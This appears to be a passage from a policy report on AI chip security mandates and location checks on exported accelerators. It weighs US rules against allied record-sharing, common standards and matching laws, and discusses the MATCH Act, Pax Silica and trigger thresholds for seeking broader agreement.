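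However, the plan depends on the lead. It could stop other countries from reaching the most advanced models first, but it couldn't stop them from passing a fixed danger level later, as their stocks of chips grew and algorithms improved. That might be enough for some years if a government wanted only to stay ahead, but one that thought certain models too dangerous for anyone to build would eventually need China's agreement, and the allies' records to know whether China was keeping to it.

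## Choosing how much allied agreement to seek, and when

Washington can issue a chip security rule alone, or it can also seek agreement with its allies on shared records, a common technical standard or matching laws. The more ambitious options reach more companies, but they take longer and give more people a chance to say no. The times given here for the three agreements are rough estimates.

| Option | What it adds | Time | What Washington must offer | Who can block it | Signs of failure |
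|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule alone | A check on nearly every exported accelerator | 1 year after enactment | Reassurance to foreign buyers | Congress, the president, later Commerce through a waiver | Chips go silent and nobody learns why |
| Rule plus shared records from Taiwan and South Korea | Each chip's history, and counts of memory and packages | 6–18 months | Access to US records, and limits on their use | Both governments, and in practice the factories | Late answers, or totals that don't match |
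| Common technical standard | One check for every designer's chips, with code that allies have reviewed | 2–3 years | A real say in the design, easier export licences | Any large designer that won't build it | Each company builds its own incompatible version |
| Matching laws | A duty on Korean and Japanese designers that outlasts a change of policy in Washington | 2–5 years | Trade or security concessions | Any of the parliaments | Laws with different scopes or start dates |

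### What each option would involve

The US rule has the clearest timetable. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would report to Congress after 210 days, propose a rule by day 270 and finish it within a year. The main obstacles are in Washington. Semafor reported White House opposition to the Chip Security Act and its two companion bills, while American Compass, a conservative think tank, and two allied groups pressed House leaders to keep all three in the defence bill. Chip measures have been dropped from that bill before. According to Roll Call (2026), last year's version lost a provision that would have made chip companies serve American buyers first. The provision had support in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it.

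A record-sharing agreement wouldn't have to give Washington anyone's full customer list. If a server in Malaysia stopped responding, Commerce would send the serial numbers of the server's eight accelerators to an office in Taipei, which would ask Quanta who bought the server and pass on the shipping papers within ten working days. For the memory count, SK Hynix and Samsung would tell a neutral accountant how many stacks they had delivered for each type of chip, and the accountant would compare these figures with the packagers' totals. Officials would look at individual accounts only when the totals disagreed.

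Taiwan and South Korea would want something in return. They could reasonably ask for access to US records of chips sent to their territory and a promise that the Commerce Department won't use their companies' data in a tariff dispute. South Korea restricts the transfer of core memory technology abroad, so an agreement should cover chip counts and serial numbers but not factory yields.

A common standard depends more on chip designers than on governments. If Nvidia built only what US law required, the standard would matter very little. ISO, the main international standards body, normally allows up to three years for a new standard, though a group of companies could work faster.

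Huizenga's text gives US negotiators something to trade. In its first report, Commerce can recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips carry a security mechanism. The text also includes a disclaimer that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work. That is a fairly weak promise because it does not limit Commerce's other powers. A standard signed by several governments could make the promise firm.

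Matching allied laws would do the most to bind companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and they would offer some protection against a US waiver. They would need to be in force already, because the 30 days' notice before a waiver is far too little time for another country to pass a law.

### What allied governments can do under their own law

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (March 2025) compares the export-control powers of the United States, its main chip allies and China. The allies can generally require export licences for goods they choose themselves, but they don't have a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. A Japanese regulator, for example, can't control a chip made in Taiwan on the ground that a Japanese machine helped make it.

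Most allied export control systems grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on lists of sensitive goods. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new item. CSIS found that adding an item can take up to three years even in good conditions. Governments that want to act faster therefore use national powers. The Netherlands based its 2023 equipment rule on an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security, and Japan used a trade law from 1949. Germany, which has the same EU power, added national controls on quantum computers and some chip technology in 2024.

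Allied governments have weaker tools than the United States for blacklisting companies. The EU and its members have no equivalent of the US Entity List and must use sanctions to target a named firm. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict particular buyers, but Japan's list covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS wrote, no ally had publicly imposed such restrictions on Chinese AI and chip companies.

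Some of this has since changed. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list in June 2025, and Japan widened its checks on unlisted goods with possible military uses that October. In November 2025 the EU's updated control list took effect, adding advanced computing chips and some chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar members couldn't agree on. The EU can now act together on items that Russia would have blocked.

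These powers still cover only exports. South Korea could probably refuse an export licence for a Rebellions accelerator that had no location check, but it would need a new law to require the check on one sold to a data centre in Seoul. Export law also gives Taiwan no obvious way to make TSMC send its production ledger to a foreign government every month. The quickest solution may be for the factories to share their ledgers voluntarily, with a government agreement to protect the data.

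CSIS concludes that the gap between allied and American controls reflects differences in willingness and enforcement staff as well as missing legal powers. Allied governments are reluctant partly because they fear retaliation from Beijing. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese plant, and some carmakers had to cut production. A South Korean minister considering a chip security law would have to expect similar retaliation.

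### The equipment controls of 2022 and 2023

The controls on chipmaking machines are the best precedent for acting first and seeking allied agreement later. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and stopped Americans from servicing machines there without a licence. But ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell most of their products to the same factories. CSIS quotes a US official who acknowledged that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

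Japan and the Netherlands did join. Japan's rule, which covered 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the American one. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September, 329 days after the American one. Both governments already had the legal powers they needed, and Washington was pressing them hard.

The three sets of rules also left gaps. The Dutch rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, but not two older models that could still help to make advanced chips. The United States extended its own controls to those models in October 2023, for shipments to advanced factories, and the Netherlands took over their licensing only in September 2024. The American rules depended on which factory was buying, while the allied rules mostly depended on the type of machine. A Chinese factory that couldn't get a machine from an American supplier could sometimes get a similar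 one from Japan. Allied engineers could also keep servicing machines that American engineers weren't allowed to service.

Chinese companies bought more chipmaking equipment in the meantime. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and was 46% in the third quarter of 2023, when the Dutch rule began. The House select committee on China found in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five biggest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee blamed this partly on differences between the countries' rules.

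It is hard to say how large that part was. American companies legally made many of the sales themselves, and ASML said its Chinese customers were mostly buying machines for older kinds of chips. SMIC's best-known success, the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone released in August 2023, probably did not depend much on the delay, because SMIC had already made a simpler chip of that class by mid-2022. The gaps seem to have done more to increase the number of chips China could make than to give it a new ability.

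The United States should lose much less business by acting before its allies on chip security than it did on chipmaking tools. When American toolmakers had to stop selling to Chinese factories, the factories could turn to ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose tools were as good or better. A buyer who wants to avoid Nvidia's location check has no comparable supplier.

The later gaps are a better warning for anyone negotiating matching laws, because the allies still required licenses for different machines two years after agreeing in principle. If South Korea's law covered accelerators above one threshold and the American rule used another, a designer could build a chip that fell between the two. The start dates should match too, since Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM when they had a month's notice of a ban.

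### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act is the House's main proposal for a joint approach with countries in the chip supply chain, and it tries to close the equipment gaps. The fullest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which went before the Foreign Affairs Committee in April. It would work in stages:

- Within 90 days, US officials identify the equipment that China can't yet make well in large numbers, and the Chinese factories that matter most.
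- From the first day, they ask each "allied supplier country" to stop selling that equipment to China, to stop supplying those factories with anything made with US technology, and to require licences for servicing machines there.
- After 120 days, they tell Congress how the talks are going and what further incentives the allies might need.
- By day 240, they either certify that every supplier country has complied or give Congress a list of those that haven't.

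Commerce would have to extend US controls to equipment from any country on the list. It could do so even if a machine's only American content was a single chip, or if the chip was foreign but made with American tools. Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days. They could lift the controls on a country that later complied, but would have to reimpose them if it backed out. The text exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, which would presumably protect the large memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

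Baumgartner's June amendment, which proposed adding the bill to the defence bill, kept the 240-day deadline. It added that officials should consult allies when choosing the equipment, and it allowed officials to keep their certifications to Congress confidential. By November the deadline had shrunk to 150 days, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). In 2022–23 neither Japan nor the Netherlands would have met even the 240-day deadline, though Japan would have met it with the extension. Both could move faster now because they would be amending existing rules.

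The Dutch have reacted angrily to the bill. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). His priority was to get the bill out of the defence package. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also argued it would hurt European industry. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

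Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. He also offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with a motive to play up the dispute, but The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) also describes a united European front and preparations in Brussels for a possible trade confrontation.

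The MATCH Act's requirements for allies cover chipmaking machines, their parts and their servicing, but not chip security mechanisms. A government could comply fully and still have no rule about checking where an accelerator is. The bill also defines a supplier country as one that makes the important equipment, so it is aimed mostly at the Netherlands and Japan, while chip records would have to come from Taiwan and South Korea.

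This makes the quarrel less damaging to a chip security mandate than it first appears. Tracing a smuggled server doesn't require Dutch help. But officials in Seoul and Taipei can see how Washington treats an ally that hesitates, and they may fear that a voluntary request for records will become a demand with a deadline and penalties. Commerce would do better to negotiate over records separately and soon.

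### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a much friendlier forum. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make the supply chains for chips and AI more secure. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, lists the first seven signatories of the Pax Silica declaration as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. The European Commission announced in June that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

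Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes Taiwan as a guest, while Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that Taiwan supports the declaration. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the two usually make agreements through unofficial offices. They could make a record-sharing deal the same way, which might be easier than making Taiwan a full member of a larger group.

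Focus Taiwan (2026) reported from the June meeting that members promise to reduce excessive dependence on countries such as China and to build links with reliable suppliers. ITIF describes new work on industrial capacity and infrastructure. None of these commitments requires chips to transmit their location or factories to share their records, and they set no penalty for a country that ignores them.

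Nearly three dozen countries have signed a second Pax Silica declaration, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that disliked a chip security law could cite the declaration in objecting to Washington, which could be awkward for supporters of a mandate.

| Route | What it asks of allied governments | If they refuse | Does it cover chip security mechanisms? |
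|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supply chains and less dependence on China | No set penalty | No |
| MATCH Act | Controls on equipment, parts and servicing that match American ones | Commerce extends US controls to their equipment | No |
| Chip Security Act | Nothing directly, though their companies may have to supply records | The US rule applies to exported chips anyway | Yes |

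Washington has a forum for discussing chips with its allies and a bill that threatens some of those allies, but it is not negotiating the rules that a chip security mandate would need. Pax Silica is probably the best place to start. A small group including the United States, South Korea and Japan could draft the common standard, with Taiwan's companies taking part as technical experts.

### A decision about diversion

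Suppose a Commerce official who wants to catch smuggled accelerators has to decide whether to delay the US rule for a year to win allied support. American designers will sell about 6.3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States in 2026. If 80% of them would have reported reliably under the rule, a year's delay would mean about 5 million more are sold without a working check. Sales are growing, so the actual number would be higher.

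The official should issue the rule on time, open talks about records with Taipei and Seoul at once, and leave matching laws for later. If records from Taiwan and South Korea raised the reliable share from 80% to 90%, another 630,000 H100-equivalents a year would be under effective control. Even a two-point increase would add about 126,000. Matching laws would bring in the allied designers' own chips, perhaps 20,000 H100-equivalents this year.

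The equipment controls suggest that Washington can act first and still win allied support, since Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join within months of the American rule. Allies may have less reason to help with a system that already exists, but acting first also gives Nvidia a motive to lobby for allied rules, as it would rather not be the only company whose chips carry a location check. The rule should still leave room for changes, because if Commerce fixes the format of every signed reply before talking to anyone, South Korea can only accept or reject it.

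### A decision about a treaty

An official preparing for a limit on AI training has a different problem, because the treaty may never come. It makes sense to take the steps that require few resources now but would be impossible later, and to put off those that require many.

The cheapest option is to have the factories keep their production records for ten years without showing them to anyone. If no treaty is signed, the companies will only have paid for data storage.

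The accuracy of those records would help determine which treaty is possible. Records that missed 1% of this year's chips could still support the highest cap researchers have proposed. A cap low enough for 10,000 H100s to exceed in a month would need records accurate to 0.03%, which looks unachievable. Negotiators who choose a cap before they know how accurate the records are may agree to one that inspectors can't check.

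A common standard is also worth starting early, provided that engineers from outside the alliance can examine it. The case for matching laws is less clear. Laws passed now would be designed to keep chips out of China, and governments would have to rewrite them for a treaty that China had joined. But legislation is slow, so allied governments should begin drafting now if the official expects serious negotiations within about two years. If a treaty looks more distant, the official can wait, because every member would have to pass new laws to carry it out anyway.

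### When to ask for more

A trigger has to come before the problem does, because agreements take time. Suppose Washington could tolerate allied-designed chips without a compatible mechanism until they reached a share *s* of the chips going to countries other than the United States and China. If that share grows by a factor of *r* each year and a law takes *L* years, talks should start when the share reaches

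trigger = *s* ÷ *r*ᴸ.

If the limit is 5%, allied designers' share doubles every year and a law takes two years, talks would begin when the share reached 1.25%. The share is now about 0.3%, so at that rate it would reach that level around the end of 2028. There may well be more time, because allied designers would have to increase their output more than fourfold a year to double their share while American output was also doubling. Commerce's yearly comparison of foreign and American chips could be used to measure the share.

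| What to measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips that respond, or that an inspector finds within 60 days | Below 90% for two quarters | Make shared records the first priority |
| Investigations waiting for records in Taiwan or South Korea | More than a quarter wait over 60 days | Replace informal requests with a binding agreement |
| Allied-designed share of chips outside the United States and China | 1.25% | Open talks on a standard and a law with the designer's government |
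| HBM stacks unaccounted for | 350,000 a year in two audits running | Ask allied governments to make factory reporting compulsory |
| US–China talks on a training limit | Formal announcement | Bring outside engineers into the standard, and start drafting laws |

The thresholds are judgements, and an official could defend others. The memory threshold of 350,000 missing stacks comes from a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which about 100,000 H100s could exceed in a month. A B300 does about 2.3 times the arithmetic of an H100 and uses eight stacks, so the missing stacks could supply about 44,000 B300s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The threshold is less than 1% of the roughly 47 million stacks Nvidia alone would need each year if all its chips used eight. A single bad estimate of scrap could trigger it, so it should require two audits.

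Officials cannot use the memory trigger yet. Public estimates of HBM are far too rough to detect 350,000 stacks, and officials could get the memory makers' own figures only through an agreement to share records. With a US rule alone, Washington therefore could not see one of the main signs that it needed more help.

Growth in Chinese exports calls for a different response. If Huawei's chips reached 5% of the market outside the United States and China, a South Korean law would not help. Washington would have to find out why buyers were leaving. If they objected to the location check, it could offer them the reviewed code and a firm promise not to shut chips down remotely. If they couldn't get licences for Nvidia's chips, Commerce could fix that itself.
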